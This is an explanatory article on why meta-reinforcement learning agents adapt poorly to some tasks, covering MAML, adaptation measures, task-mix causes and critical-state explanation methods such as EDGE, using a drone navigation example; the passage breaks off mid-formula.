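# Explaining poor adaptation in meta-reinforcement learning through critical states and critical tasks

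## Reinforcement learning, meta-learning and the two kinds of explanation

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, or agent, on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from very little experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns one problem by trial and error, which is slow. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) estimates that an agent starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions even for a task as simple as finding a goal on a flat plane. After training on many such goals, an agent can find a new one within a handful of attempts. It usually adapts well to some goals and badly to others, and a small, recent literature tries to explain the bad cases.

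Suppose engineers train a drone controller in simulation on 300 goal positions in a large room. The controller never receives the coordinates of a goal. It makes a few trial flights, collects a score that rises as the drone gets nearer to the goal, adjusts itself, and then makes the flight that is evaluated. This works for most new goals, but when the goal is in one particular corner, the drone keeps ending up well short after the same number of trial flights.

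A useful explanation identifies something that someone could change and implies that the outcome would change with it. "The drone scored badly" only restates the problem, and "the corner is unusual" may be true but gives an engineer nothing to act on. For example, the drone may take one bad turn halfway through the flight, or the 300 training goals may have included too few like this one. The trial flights may never have come close enough to the corner to reveal where the goal was, or the adjustment after them may have been too small.

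Stoican et al. (2026), in *Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction*, report that adaptation is harder than researchers had assumed, even when the agent has full information about the task. A drone might therefore have all the relevant data about its goal and still adapt badly, so poor adaptation alone doesn't show that the drone never found out where to go.

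### States, actions and returns

The methods in this field all use the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning, and the drone can supply the examples.

- The **state** *s* is the information that describes the situation at one time step, such as the drone's position and velocity.
- The **action** *a* is what the agent does in that state, here a command to the motors.
- The **reward** *r* is a number that the environment returns after each action, for instance minus the squared distance to the goal.
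- The **policy** π is the agent's rule for acting; π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*.
- The **return** *G* is the total reward of an episode (one flight from start to finish), with later rewards usually counting for less.
- The **action-value function** *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the return that the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it takes action *a* there and follows π afterwards.

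Written out, the return of an episode with time steps 0 to *T* is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … + γᵀ*r*ᴛ

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, for which the usual symbol is *J*(π).

The *Q*-value of an action depends on what the agent does next under its own policy, so an unskilled agent may get little out of an action that an expert would exploit. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines *Q* alongside the state-value function *V*(*s*), which is the expected return from *s* when the policy picks the first action too. Comparing *Q* for different actions in one state shows how much the choice matters there.

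A **task** is a complete decision problem: a set of states and actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function, and a distribution of starting positions. Tasks in a family commonly share their states and actions but differ in the rest. Moving the drone's goal changes only the reward function. Hanging a weight under the drone changes the dynamics, so the same motor command produces a different movement.

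### How a meta-policy adapts

The best-known method for fast adaptation is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* for classification, regression and reinforcement learning. MAML learns a good starting point for adaptation. The policy is a neural network, and all its weights before it has seen the new task are the meta-parameters, written θ. The policy they define is the meta-policy.

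Given task *i*, the agent flies a few episodes with the meta-policy and takes a gradient step, a small change of the weights in the direction that raises the return fastest:

θᵢ′ = θ + α ∇*J*ᵢ(θ)

Here *J*ᵢ(θ) is the expected return on task *i* of the policy with weights θ, ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights, α is the size of the step, and θᵢ′ are the adapted weights for that task alone. This is the inner step. The outer objective then chooses θ so that the policies *after* the inner step do well across the training tasks:

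maximise over θ:  Σᵢ *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′) = Σᵢ *J*ᵢ(θ + α ∇*J*ᵢ(θ))

Finn and colleagues write both formulas with a loss to minimise, which in reinforcement learning is minus the expected sum of rewards; the content is the same. Training alternates between the two levels. The algorithm draws a batch of tasks, flies episodes on each with the current θ, computes each θᵢ′, flies fresh episodes with each adapted policy, and uses those to update θ:

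θ ← θ + β ∇ Σᵢ *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′)

with β as the outer step size. Because nobody can differentiate through an unknown environment, the algorithm estimates the gradients from sampled episodes, and every further inner step needs new flights.

The outer update contains a gradient of a gradient. By the chain rule, task *i* contributes (I + α∇²*J*ᵢ(θ)) ∇*J*ᵢ(θᵢ′), where I is the identity matrix and ∇²*J*ᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second derivatives may matter little for training. When Finn and colleagues dropped them on an image-classification benchmark, accuracy with one example per class fell from 48.7% to 48.1%. However, they add substantial computation when calculating how much one training task shaped θ.

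One of the original experiments resembles a simplified drone navigation task. A point moves inside a unit square towards a goal that changes from task to task. The policy receives only the point's position, the reward is the negative squared distance to the goal, and an episode ends when the point comes within 0.01 of the goal or after 100 steps. Finn and colleagues trained the meta-policy to do as well as possible after a single inner step based on 20 episodes.

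An even smaller example shows how MAML can adapt poorly to a rare task. Suppose the controller has one weight, θ, which is the drone's position on a line, and the return for a goal at *g* is −(θ − *g*)². With α = 0.25, the inner step moves the drone halfway to the goal, and the best starting point for the outer objective is the mean of the training goals. If nine training goals are at 0 and one is at 10, the mean is 1. After adapting, the drone is 0.5 units from a new goal at 0, for a return of −0.25, but 4.5 units from a new goal at 10, for a return of −20.25. Counting the goal at 10 twice in training would move the starting point to about 1.8, which would raise the return at 10 to about −16.7 and lower the return at 0 to about −0.83.

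Real policies have thousands of weights or more and may not behave like a point on a line. But the arithmetic still shows that, because the objective is a sum over tasks, small gains on many tasks can outweigh a large loss on a few. The meta-policy can therefore be the best available under the training objective and still be a poor starting point for the corner.

The other main family of methods keeps the network's weights fixed after training and adapts through the agent's memory. In RL², which Beck and colleagues present as the standard example, a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) reads the current state, the last action and the last reward. Its memory persists from one trial flight to the next, so the agent's behaviour changes as evidence builds up. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) also divides the landmark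 algorithms into gradient-based and memory-based ones. A related approach estimates a description of the task and gives it to the policy as an extra input. *MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a quadrotor controller of this sort. An encoder turns past observations, actions and rewards into a probability distribution over a hidden task variable *z*, and the policy acts on the drone's observations together with *z*. After training only in simulation, the controller flew a real quadrotor through mass changes of up to 66.7% and, in separate tests, with one rotor losing up to 70% of its thrust. If such a controller fails, there is no inner gradient step to inspect, and the fault may lie in the estimate of *z* or in how the policy uses it.

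### Where the flight went wrong, and which training tasks lie behind it

Researchers have looked for two kinds of explanation for failures like the drone's. State-level explanations identify where in an episode the return was decided, and task-level explanations identify which training tasks shaped the meta-policy that failed.

For the state-level question, suppose a pillar stands between the drone's starting point and the bad corner. At step 40 of a 100-step flight, the drone can pass the pillar on the right or on the left, and *Q* is −20 for going right and −60 for going left. The drone goes left into a dead end, and from then on its choices differ in value by only a point or two. A state-level explanation would single out step 40. Methods differ in how they find such steps. The method in *RICE* (2024), a paper on agents whose training has stalled, uses a second neural network that takes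 the current state and scores how important that step is to the agent's final reward. A state with a high score is a **critical state**, so which states are critical depends on the measure used.

The task-level question is about the training tasks rather than the flight. Perhaps only six of the 300 training goals lay behind the pillar, and nearly all the others rewarded passing obstacles on the left. The explanation would name those six as the **critical tasks**, the training tasks most relevant to performance on the corner goals. An engineer who knows about step 40 can inspect the turn, but does not yet know which simulations to run again. The list of six goals helps with that choice, but not with finding the moment when the flight failed. Both explanations of the failure can be correct, and neither can be derived from the other.

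Meta-learning also complicates the state-level question because there are two kinds of flight to examine. In the final flight, a state matters because of the reward that follows. In a trial flight, it may matter mainly because of what the drone learns there, since the adapted policy depends on the data from that flight. Beck and colleagues note that some applications do not count the return of the trial flights, so that the agent can explore freely. A method that identifies only the steps that decided the final flight's return could miss the trial flight in which the drone turned back just before the corner.

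Most research on explaining reinforcement learning concerns agents that have already been trained. Saulières reviews over 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. State-level explanation of a failed flight belongs in the second group, although the term "critical states" is also used in work that summarises an entire policy for a human reader through such states. Task-level explanation fits this scheme less easily because it explains how the policy came about. It fits an older classification that Saulières describes, which includes explanations that trace behaviour to past experience.

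The clearest case for explaining at the level of tasks comes from supervised meta-learning, where each task is a fixed set of labelled examples. In *TLXML*, Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues (2025) observe that most explanation methods examine a model's behaviour around individual inputs. They argue that this misses what is distinctive about meta-learning, namely that the adapted model depends on both the few examples from the new task and the whole collection of earlier tasks. They add that a list of past tasks should be easier for non-specialists to use than an explanation of a single input. The first argument follows from MAML's formulas, since the training tasks determine θ and the new data determine the step away from it, but the formulas have no bearing on the second, which is a claim about users.

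The formulas carry over from supervised learning to reinforcement learning more easily than the evidence does. An image classifier adapts to examples it is given, whereas a drone collects its own data using the meta-policy whose quality is in question. A poor meta-policy can therefore hurt adaptation both by being a bad starting point and by gathering uninformative data. A method that ranks training tasks reliably for image classifiers has not yet been tested on the second problem.

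Attempts to explain poor adaptation in meta-reinforcement learning itself are very new. In *Leveraging Explanation to Improve Generalization of Meta Reinforcement Learning*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Liu and Zhu take the idea of explaining a bad outcome by the data most critical to it and apply it to whole training tasks. They start with a meta-policy that adapts well to some tasks and poorly to others, and look for the training tasks "most relevant to achieve good performance" on the poorly adapted ones. This task-level explanation would give the engineers a list of training goals, but they would need another method to find the turn at the pillar.

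## What it means to adapt poorly to a task

An engineer needs a measure of adaptation to judge whether the drone adapts poorly to the corner. Researchers use three, and which task counts as the worst can depend on the measure. As before, *J*ᵢ(θ) and *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′) are the expected returns on task *i* before and after adaptation. *B*ᵢ is the highest expected return any policy could achieve on that task.

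- The **return after adaptation** is *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′).
- The **gain from adaptation** is *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′) − *J*ᵢ(θ), the return after minus the return before.
- The **gap** to the best attainable return is *B*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ(θᵢ′).

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Task | Return before | Return after | Best attainable | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in the open | −50 | −15 | −10 | 35 | 5 |
| Goal beside the starting point | −10 | −14 | −8 | −4 | 6 |
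| Distant goal, heavy load | −120 | −85 | −80 | 35 | 5 |
| Corner behind the pillar | −90 | −60 | −20 | 30 | 40 |

The heavy load has the lowest return, but it is hard for any agent, and the drone scores within 5 points of a perfect controller. The goal beside the starting point has the lowest gain, since adapting lowers the return by 4 points there, although the drone still flies well. The corner ranks worst only when tasks are compared by the gap between the drone's return and a perfect controller's. Setting a threshold on return doesn't isolate the corner either, because listing every task with a return below −50 would also include the heavy load. Listing every task with a gap above 20 would include only the corner.

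Gain and gap add up to *B*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ(θ), the meta-policy's initial room for improvement. A small gain is therefore weak evidence of poor adaptation on a task where the meta-policy had almost no room to improve.

The confusion between hard tasks and badly learned ones occurs in real benchmarks. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to run at a target speed. Returns were highest near speed zero, where the robot only has to stand still, and were higher for slow targets outside the training range than for fast targets inside it. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use the gap instead of raw returns, which they warn can mislead because the best return varies between tasks.

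The gap is hard to measure in practice because *B*ᵢ is unknown. Lin and colleagues estimate it by training further on the task until they have a nearly optimal policy. This takes a lot of computation, and if the policy falls short of optimal, they underestimate the gap. The gap on the final flight also leaves out poor performance on the trial flights. *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti and Tamar, 2024) includes it by adding up the shortfall over all episodes on the new task, a total known as regret. A drone that flies badly nine times and perfectly on the tenth has no gap at the end but a large regret.

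### When adapting makes things worse

Negative gains like the one in the table also occur in experiments. Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, trained MAML on two simulated robots, Half-Cheetah and Ant, with a different target velocity for each task. They gave the meta-policy about 20 episodes on a task, took one gradient step, and compared the returns before and after it across a range of velocities. The step usually raised the return, but it clearly lowered it for target velocities from 0.6 to 1.1 on Half-Cheetah and from 0.6 to 1.6 on Ant. They call this **negative adaptation** and report it even for velocities within the training range, so unfamiliarity with the task can't fully explain it.

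The drops seemed to occur on tasks where the unadapted policy already performed best. Deleu and Bengio suspect that the meta-policy had overspecialised on those tasks, though they did not test this separately. In a second experiment, the only two tasks were running forwards and running backwards. The unadapted Half-Cheetah policy was much better at running backwards, and adaptation improved it little on that task but did not severely reduce its return.

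MAML's objective permits this because it never compares the returns before and after the inner step. In the one-weight drone example from the previous section, the meta-policy starts at 1, so a goal at 1 already gets the maximum return of 0. If noise in the trial flights throws the gradient estimate off by 0.8, a step size of 0.25 moves the drone 0.2 away from the goal and the return falls to −0.04. For a goal at 10, the effect of the same error would be trivial compared with the gain.

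Deleu and Bengio proposed adding a constraint to the objective. Let Γ be the return before adaptation minus the return after it. The constraint is

Pr( Pr(Γ ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the inner probability is over episodes on one task and the outer one is over tasks. In words, adaptation must do no harm with probability at least 1 − β, on at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks. In early trials this did not significantly reduce negative adaptation.

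Mehta and colleagues later found that returns can also fall on tasks where the meta-policy does poorly before adaptation. When a simulated humanoid had to run in a given direction, good returns stayed good after the gradient step, while poor ones stagnated or, more often, got worse. They also report a nearly linear relation between the return after adaptation and the gain. Part of this relation arises because the gain is calculated from the return after adaptation, but the drops in return are real. A negative gain can therefore occur on tasks the meta-policy had already mastered or on tasks it handled poorly.

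### Early work on choosing the training tasks

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the choice of training tasks matters. They took the point-navigation problem from the original MAML experiments and changed only the square from which training goals came. All five training runs converged when the coordinates were between −0.5 and 0.5, the standard setting. Three converged with a range of ±0.3, two with ±1, and only one with ±2, which covered every goal in the test.

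Their remedy was a curriculum, which chooses the training tasks as training proceeds. A second network classifies episodes as coming from before or after adaptation, and the curriculum favours tasks where the two are easy to distinguish. This is a rough guide to failure, since successful adaptation also changes behaviour. The curriculum made point navigation more stable, but it helped little when an ant-like robot had to reach goals or run at target speeds, and it did not fix the humanoid's negative adaptation.

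Lin and colleagues went directly for the worst case. Their method learns one model of the dynamics for all tasks and looks for the model that minimises the largest gap:

minimise over models:  max over tasks *i* of (*B*ᵢ − return on task *i* of the policy trained in the model)

The algorithm trains a policy inside the current model, measures its shortfall in the real environment, and shifts the task's parameters to increase that shortfall. It then collects data on this harder task and refits the model. For comparison, Lin and colleagues ran the same learning method with tasks drawn at random. After 20 training tasks each, the versions with random tasks did well in the middle of the task range but badly at its edges, where the adversarial version had a much smaller shortfall. The adversarial version also did better on velocities up to 5 after training on velocities up to 3.

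Only the choice of tasks differed, so this comparison is good evidence that the choice can cause failures. But it covers an easier problem than the drone's, because the method receives each new task's reward function and so never has to locate the goal.

In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) argue that a meta-policy trained for a wide range of tasks adapts more slowly, while one trained for a narrow range fails outside it. They therefore trained several meta-policies for increasing amounts of shift from the training tasks, then used a selection procedure to choose among them on the new tasks. In four simulated environments, this matched or beat three standard methods. Its performance declined as the shift grew, but its advantage over the other methods increased. Selection took up to 250 rounds of adaptation, so the approach suits a lasting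 change in the tasks better than a single unusual task.

### Causes that lie in the mix of training tasks

A cause lies in the mix if choosing or weighting the training tasks differently, with everything else unchanged, would remove the failure. Suppose someone knew the ideal meta-parameters, those with the highest average return after adaptation on the tasks the drone will actually face. The average gap then splits into two parts:

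average gap = (best attainable return − return with ideal meta-parameters) + (return with ideal meta-parameters − return with the trained ones)

Changing the mix can shrink only the second part. The split depends on which tasks count. If the corner were the only goal of interest, the ideal meta-policy would fly there without adapting.

**Too few similar training tasks** can cause poor adaptation. The failing tasks would then cluster where training tasks are sparse, and adding training tasks there would close the performance gap. The experiments by Lin and colleagues fit this description. Often, though, the cause is only a guess. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports that one gradient step consistently helped a simulated robot arm, but that the arm struggled with pulling levers and precise insertion. It suggests that eight training tasks may be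 too few, and that gradient steps may be unable to produce such different behaviour. More training tasks would help only with the first problem, and the study does not distinguish between the two.

**Conflict between training tasks** occurs when the meta-policy does badly on some tasks but would do well on them if it trained without certain others. The drone with nine goals at 0 and one at 10 is an example. Mehta and colleagues say that sampling very different tasks can cause such interference, but their experiments don't isolate it, because widening the range of goals from ±0.5 to ±2 adds conflicting goals and also makes each central goal 16 times rarer.

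The humanoid results don't fit a simple account of conflict either. For a heading of 30°, the return was about 65 after training on all directions, 221 (±92) after training on 0–180°, and 83 (±32) after training on 0–60°. If conflict were the main problem, training on the narrowest range should have given the highest return. A heading of 330° after training on 180–360° mirrors the 0–180° case and is equally hard, but its return was only about 81. With five runs per setting, some of the differences between tasks may be luck, so repeating the training with new random seeds is a sensible check before looking for a cause.

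An agent may adapt poorly because **the test task is outside the training distribution**. It would then perform well across the training tasks but very poorly on new kinds of task. MetaWorld, a benchmark of 50 manipulation skills for a simulated robot arm, tests this by holding some skills back. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which leading methods struggled with an unseen skill even after training on 45 others. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a new method that matched standard meta-reinforcement learning on 45 training skills but failed on the five held-out ones. In one mode, the same agent adapted to a simple goal-reaching reward in all 50 environments, so the failure came from the held-out skills themselves rather than the unfamiliar surroundings.

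Adding suitable training tasks might repair such a failure, so it counts as a problem with the mix of training tasks. However, there may be no existing training task that resembles the failing one.

Recent theory describes when more tasks should help. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the difference between the average return on *n* training tasks and the average return on the target tasks, for rewards between 0 and 1:

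difference ≤ [ √(2*D*) + √(2*I*₁/*n*) + √(2*I*₂/*n*) ] / (1 − γ)

*D* measures the mismatch between the training and target distributions, and Liu splits it into differences in starting states, dynamics and rewards. *I*₁ measures how strongly the meta-parameters depend on the particular training tasks drawn, and its term shrinks as the number of tasks, *n*, grows. *I*₂ sums how much each adapted policy depends on its own task. This sum grows with *n*, so its term remains even with unlimited training tasks.

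Another of Liu's results covers target tasks that make up a small part of a broad training set. The bound then contains a sum over all the training tasks, divided by the number of relevant ones. If six of 300 training goals are behind the pillar, adding more goals in the open adds terms to the sum but leaves the divisor at six. More tasks can therefore weaken the guarantee unless they improve the meta-parameters enough to compensate.

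These bounds are upper limits on averages, so they don't show where adaptation fails. Returns under Liu's assumptions can't differ by more than 1/(1 − γ), so the first bound is uninformative once *D* reaches 0.5. The difference between training and target returns can also be small when the drone adapts badly to every task. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a similar comparison, the meta-generalisation error, as a sign of overfitting to the training tasks, but it also has to be read alongside the gap on individual tasks to show where the drone fails.

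### Causes that lie elsewhere

**Exploration may never gather the informative data.** In that case, the drone's trial flights would miss the places where this task differs from others, but the drone would adapt well if given data from a better set of flights. Ajay and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that searches efficiently for goals inside the training range but fails to find those just beyond it. The robot's failure is partly due to the mix of training tasks, because it learned its search pattern from them.

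Some of the difficulty would remain under any mix of training tasks, because even a perfectly trained agent has to find out which task it faces. Mutti and Tamar study this problem by assuming that the agent already knows every possible task perfectly. In their setting, any two tasks differ noticeably in the outcome of at least one action in one state. The agent can go to such a state, rule out the less likely task, and repeat until one candidate remains. They prove that, without further structure among the tasks, worst-case regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Regret is lower if, for example, the tasks form clusters that the agent can tell apart first.

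In methods that infer a hidden task variable, poor exploration can also harm training. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that early in training, when the policy still explores poorly, the component that identifies the task learns from limited or biased data.

Even a sound exploration strategy can produce a bad adaptation sample, meaning an unlucky set of trial flights. If the drone then repeated the adaptation on the same task with new flights, its return would be good on some attempts and bad on others. An exploration strategy that always misses the corner would fail nearly every time.

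The best evidence comes from supervised image classification. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) held the trained model and the task fixed and varied only the labelled images used for adaptation. A search procedure replaced one image at a time with whichever candidate reduced accuracy most. With one image for each of five classes, MAML's accuracy on one benchmark averaged 56.5% for random images, but the search found ordinary, correctly labelled images that lowered it to 5.9% and others that raised it to 80.0%. With ten images per class, the worst case was still only 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. Because these samples were found by deliberate search, the results show how bad a sample can be but not how often such samples occur.

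Agarwal and colleagues also tried training on the worst samples. For one method, this raised worst-case accuracy on training tasks from 9.7% to 93.5%, but worst-case accuracy on new tasks stayed at about 5%. They expect the sensitivity to appear in other uses of meta-learning but say this needs testing. A drone's sample consists of whole flights that its own policy produced, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for drones.

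**A poor step size.** If the inner step is too small, more steps on the same data would keep raising the return. If it is too large, the return would stall or fall, and a smaller step would help. In the one-weight example, the inner step halved the distance to the goal. On a task with return −4(θ − *g*)², which penalizes errors four times as heavily, the same step size moves the drone past the goal to a point equally far on the other side, so the return does not change. One step size can thus suit most tasks and fail on a few. Liu's bound for a noisy version of gradient-based meta-reinforcement learning also loosens as the inner step size grows relative to the added noise. But this result is theoretical, without experiments, and a looser bound need not mean a lower return.

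The policy network may have too little capacity, meaning it is too small or too simple to represent good behaviour on all the tasks. A larger network trained on the same mix would then do better, whereas a failure due to thin coverage should largely remain. The evidence for limited capacity is weak. Lin and colleagues gave several standard methods the task's parameters as an extra input and found that this did not necessarily help. They conjecture that the best policy depends on those parameters in a way too complex for the networks to express, but they did not test this by varying the size of the network. Limited capacity can also be hard to distinguish from conflict between tasks, because tasks that interfere with each other in a small network may not do so in a larger one.

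## Finding critical states by predicting the return

The simplest way to find the point where the drone's flight went wrong is to compare the actions available in each state. The **value gap** is the difference between the highest and the lowest action value there:

*I*(*s*) = max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The returns for going right (−20) and going left (−60) differ by 40 points at the pillar, but the gap is only a point or two in the dead end.

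Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used this measure to summarise an agent's behaviour for people. It came from research on agents that teach other agents, where it had helped to choose when to teach. They explain that missing a motorway exit can delay a driver a lot, whereas missing a turn in a city matters little if the next one leads to a similar arrival time. Their program ran 50 simulated games of Pac-Man and kept five short clips around states with a large gap. Forty participants compared clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. Their odds of picking the better agent were about 2.4 times as high with these clips as with randomly chosen ones. States with a large gap therefore help people judge how good an agent is, but the experiment did not test whether they help people explain a particular defeat.

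Amir and Amir warn that the gap depends on the worst action, which a competent agent may never consider. Suppose the drone has ten motor commands in some state, nine worth −20 and one, a dive into the floor, worth −200. The gap is 180, far larger than at the pillar, although nine of the ten commands are equally good. Subtracting the average action value instead of the lowest gives 18 for this state and 20 for the pillar, so the pillar now ranks higher.

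The gap also depends on the agent's own estimates of *Q*, and Amir and Amir note that a weak agent may fail to recognise important states. If the drone wrongly estimates the value of going left at −19, it will go left into the dead end. The gap at the pillar will then be only 1, which is too small to show that the pillar is a critical state.

A more basic objection is that a value function need not reflect how much a state affects the final result. In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for critical steps without using the agent's value function. In the supplement, they also tried ranking states by their value *V*(*s*), but this identified the decisive steps poorly. They blame errors in the learned values and, more importantly, that *V* measures the return an agent can expect from a state rather than what the state contributes. For example, a drone hovering beside its goal has a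 high *V* but almost nothing left to decide. The objection applies less to the value gap, which compares actions within one state, but Guo and colleagues left action values for future work.

### EDGE: step importance from a model of whole episodes

EDGE treats the agent as a black box. It needs only recorded states, actions and rewards, and it works in four steps.

1. **Collect episodes with their results.** For Pong, a table-tennis video game, Guo and colleagues used 21,500 training episodes, each padded to 200 steps. The result to predict was a win or a loss. In games that give rewards throughout, it was the total reward.
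2. **Encode the steps.** A recurrent network reads the state and action at each step *t* and produces a list of numbers, *h*ₜ, that describes the episode so far. A small network turns the last of these lists into a description *e* of the whole episode.
3. **Model the correlations.** A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two inputs move together, usually more closely the more alike the inputs are. EDGE adds two such processes, *g* for similarities between steps and *m* for similarities between episodes, so that each step receives one number: *u*ₜ = *c*₁*g*(*h*ₜ) + *c*₂*m*(*e*).
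4. **Predict the result and read off the weights.** The last layer is a weighted sum, *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ᴛ*u*ᴛ. For a numerical return this sum is the prediction, and for wins and losses there is one such sum per outcome. The weight *w*ₜ is the importance of step *t*.

Training fits all the parts jointly, with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights towards zero. An exact calculation would relate millions of recorded steps to one another, so EDGE summarises them through 100 to 600 representative points.

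The explanation is global because the weights are the same for every episode. If the drone reaches the pillar at step 40 on one flight and step 55 on another, a single weight for step 40 can't reflect that step's importance in both. Guo and colleagues suggest adding the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones in a given episode. They also built a version with separate weights for each episode, but it was slightly worse at identifying decisive steps.

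To check an explanation, they took the highest-ranked steps of an episode and found the longest unbroken run among them. They replayed the recorded actions up to that run, substituted random actions during it, and let the agent finish the game. The score is

log(length of the run / length of the episode) − log(change in reward / largest possible change)

and lower is better. A run of 5 steps in a 100-step episode that changes the reward by 40% of the maximum scores log(0.05/0.4), or about −2.1. A 20-step run with the same effect scores only −0.7. EDGE had the best scores on Pong and on two contests between simulated robots, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend.

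In a second test, Guo and colleagues made the agent act randomly at the 30 steps that ranked highest across 2,000 games it had won, then counted its wins in new games. In Pong, the win rate fell by 65 points with EDGE's steps and by 20 to 30 points with steps from four other methods that also learn to predict the result. EDGE's advantage was much smaller in other games. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the win rate fell by 35 points with EDGE's steps and by 29 to 34 points with the others', and three of the four differences were not statistically significant.

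A much simpler measure came close to EDGE in Pong. It subtracts the probability of the agent's least likely action from that of its most likely one, much as the value gap does with *Q*. With random actions at 30 steps, this measure lowered the win rate by 62 points and EDGE lowered it by 65. With 10 steps, the drops were 50 points for this measure, 62 for EDGE, and between 4 and 13 for the four other methods. Guo and colleagues could not test the measure in the robot contests, because those agents output an action directly rather than a probability for each possible action.

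In a user study, 30 people compared EDGE with an older method that highlights parts of the picture at each step. Twenty-one found EDGE more helpful for understanding why an agent had won or lost. EDGE had no significant advantage in helping people tell a well-trained agent from a poorly trained one.

### The Deep State Identifier: which frames are enough?

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, dropped the actions as well. Their Deep State Identifier works from video frames and the return of each episode. One network, the return predictor, learns to predict the return from the full video. A second, the detector, gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the frame and 0 blanks it out. The detector learns by minimising

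λ₁ × (prediction error using the kept frames) + λ₂ × (sum of the mask values) − λ₃ × (prediction error using the discarded frames)

where the λs set the balance between the terms. The first term favours frames that suffice to predict the return, and the second favours keeping few of them. The third rewards the detector when the discarded frames are useless for prediction, so that it doesn't leave out important frames merely to keep the selection small. The two networks train in alternation, and afterwards the detector can score new videos by itself.

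Liu and colleagues first tested the detector in a small grid world where an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the critical frames by intuition, such as those just before the agent picks up the key or opens a door. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that are right with the share of labelled frames it finds, was 80.3%. With only the first term of the formula, the score was 69.0%, because the detector marked nearly every frame as critical. But the test measures agreement with human judgement, and people may be wrong about which moments mattered to the agent.

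In Pong, Liu and colleagues repeated the random-action test with the detector's 30 highest-ranked states. The win rate fell by 77.7 points, compared with the 65.5 points that Guo and colleagues had reported for EDGE. The improvement of 18.63% that Liu and colleagues describe is relative, and amounts to about 12 points.

The same agent appears to have lost about 55 points when it acted randomly at 30 randomly chosen frames, although the paper prints this number without a minus sign. If the two experiments are comparable, EDGE's steps were only about 11 points more damaging than randomly chosen ones, and the steps from the four other methods were less damaging.

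The detector's performance also depended on which policies' games it was trained on. When Liu and colleagues applied a detector trained on one policy to a policy trained from a different random seed, the win rate fell by 31 points, less than the 63 points for random frames. A detector trained on games from several policies did far better, with a drop of 85 points, and 77 points for policies with a different network architecture.

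Gradient-based adaptation in meta-reinforcement learning produces a new policy for every task, so a detector trained on the drone's flights to one goal could do worse than chance on its flights to the corner. Training on flights from many adapted policies might prevent this, but the agents in these experiments had fixed policies that did not adapt to new tasks.

Liu and colleagues also used the detected states to train a game-playing agent. The agent learns *Q* by adding up the rewards of the next few steps and using its own estimate for the rest. Ending this look-ahead at the most critical state within five steps raised the return in the game Seaquest from 1,987 to 4,147. The best fixed look-ahead they found gave 3,937, and results varied by several hundred points between runs, so the detected states helped, but perhaps no more than careful tuning.

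### Predicting the return without affecting it

EDGE and the Deep State Identifier both look for steps that help predict the return, but a step can predict the return without influencing it. Suppose half of the drone's flights pass the pillar on the right and end with a return near −20, and the other half pass on the left and end near −60. At step 40, the drone is in front of the pillar, and the frame looks the same in every flight. By step 60, the drone is either in open air or in the dead end, and nothing it does there changes the return by more than a point.

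| | Step 40, before the choice | Step 60, after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Error when predicting the return from this frame alone | 20 | about 1 |
| Difference that the choice of action makes | 40 | at most 1 |

Step 60 only shows whether the choice at step 40 went well. A detector that keeps the frames sufficient for prediction would keep step 60 and discard step 40. The third term of the Deep State Identifier's formula doesn't help, because every frame after the turn reveals the result but the frame before it does not.

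EDGE's inputs include the action at step 40, so it could also predict the return from that step. But with that action included, steps 40 and 60 contain the same information about the result, so EDGE can fit the return well without favoring the step that caused it. The value gap would pick step 40 if the estimates of *Q* were right, because it compares two actions in the same state, while the return predictors compare different flights.

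EDGE's formulas allow an even looser connection between weights and causes. Since *m*(*e*) is the same at every step of an episode, the weighted sum in the last layer equals

*c*₁ × Σₜ *w*ₜ*g*(*h*ₜ) + *c*₂*m*(*e*) × Σₜ *w*ₜ

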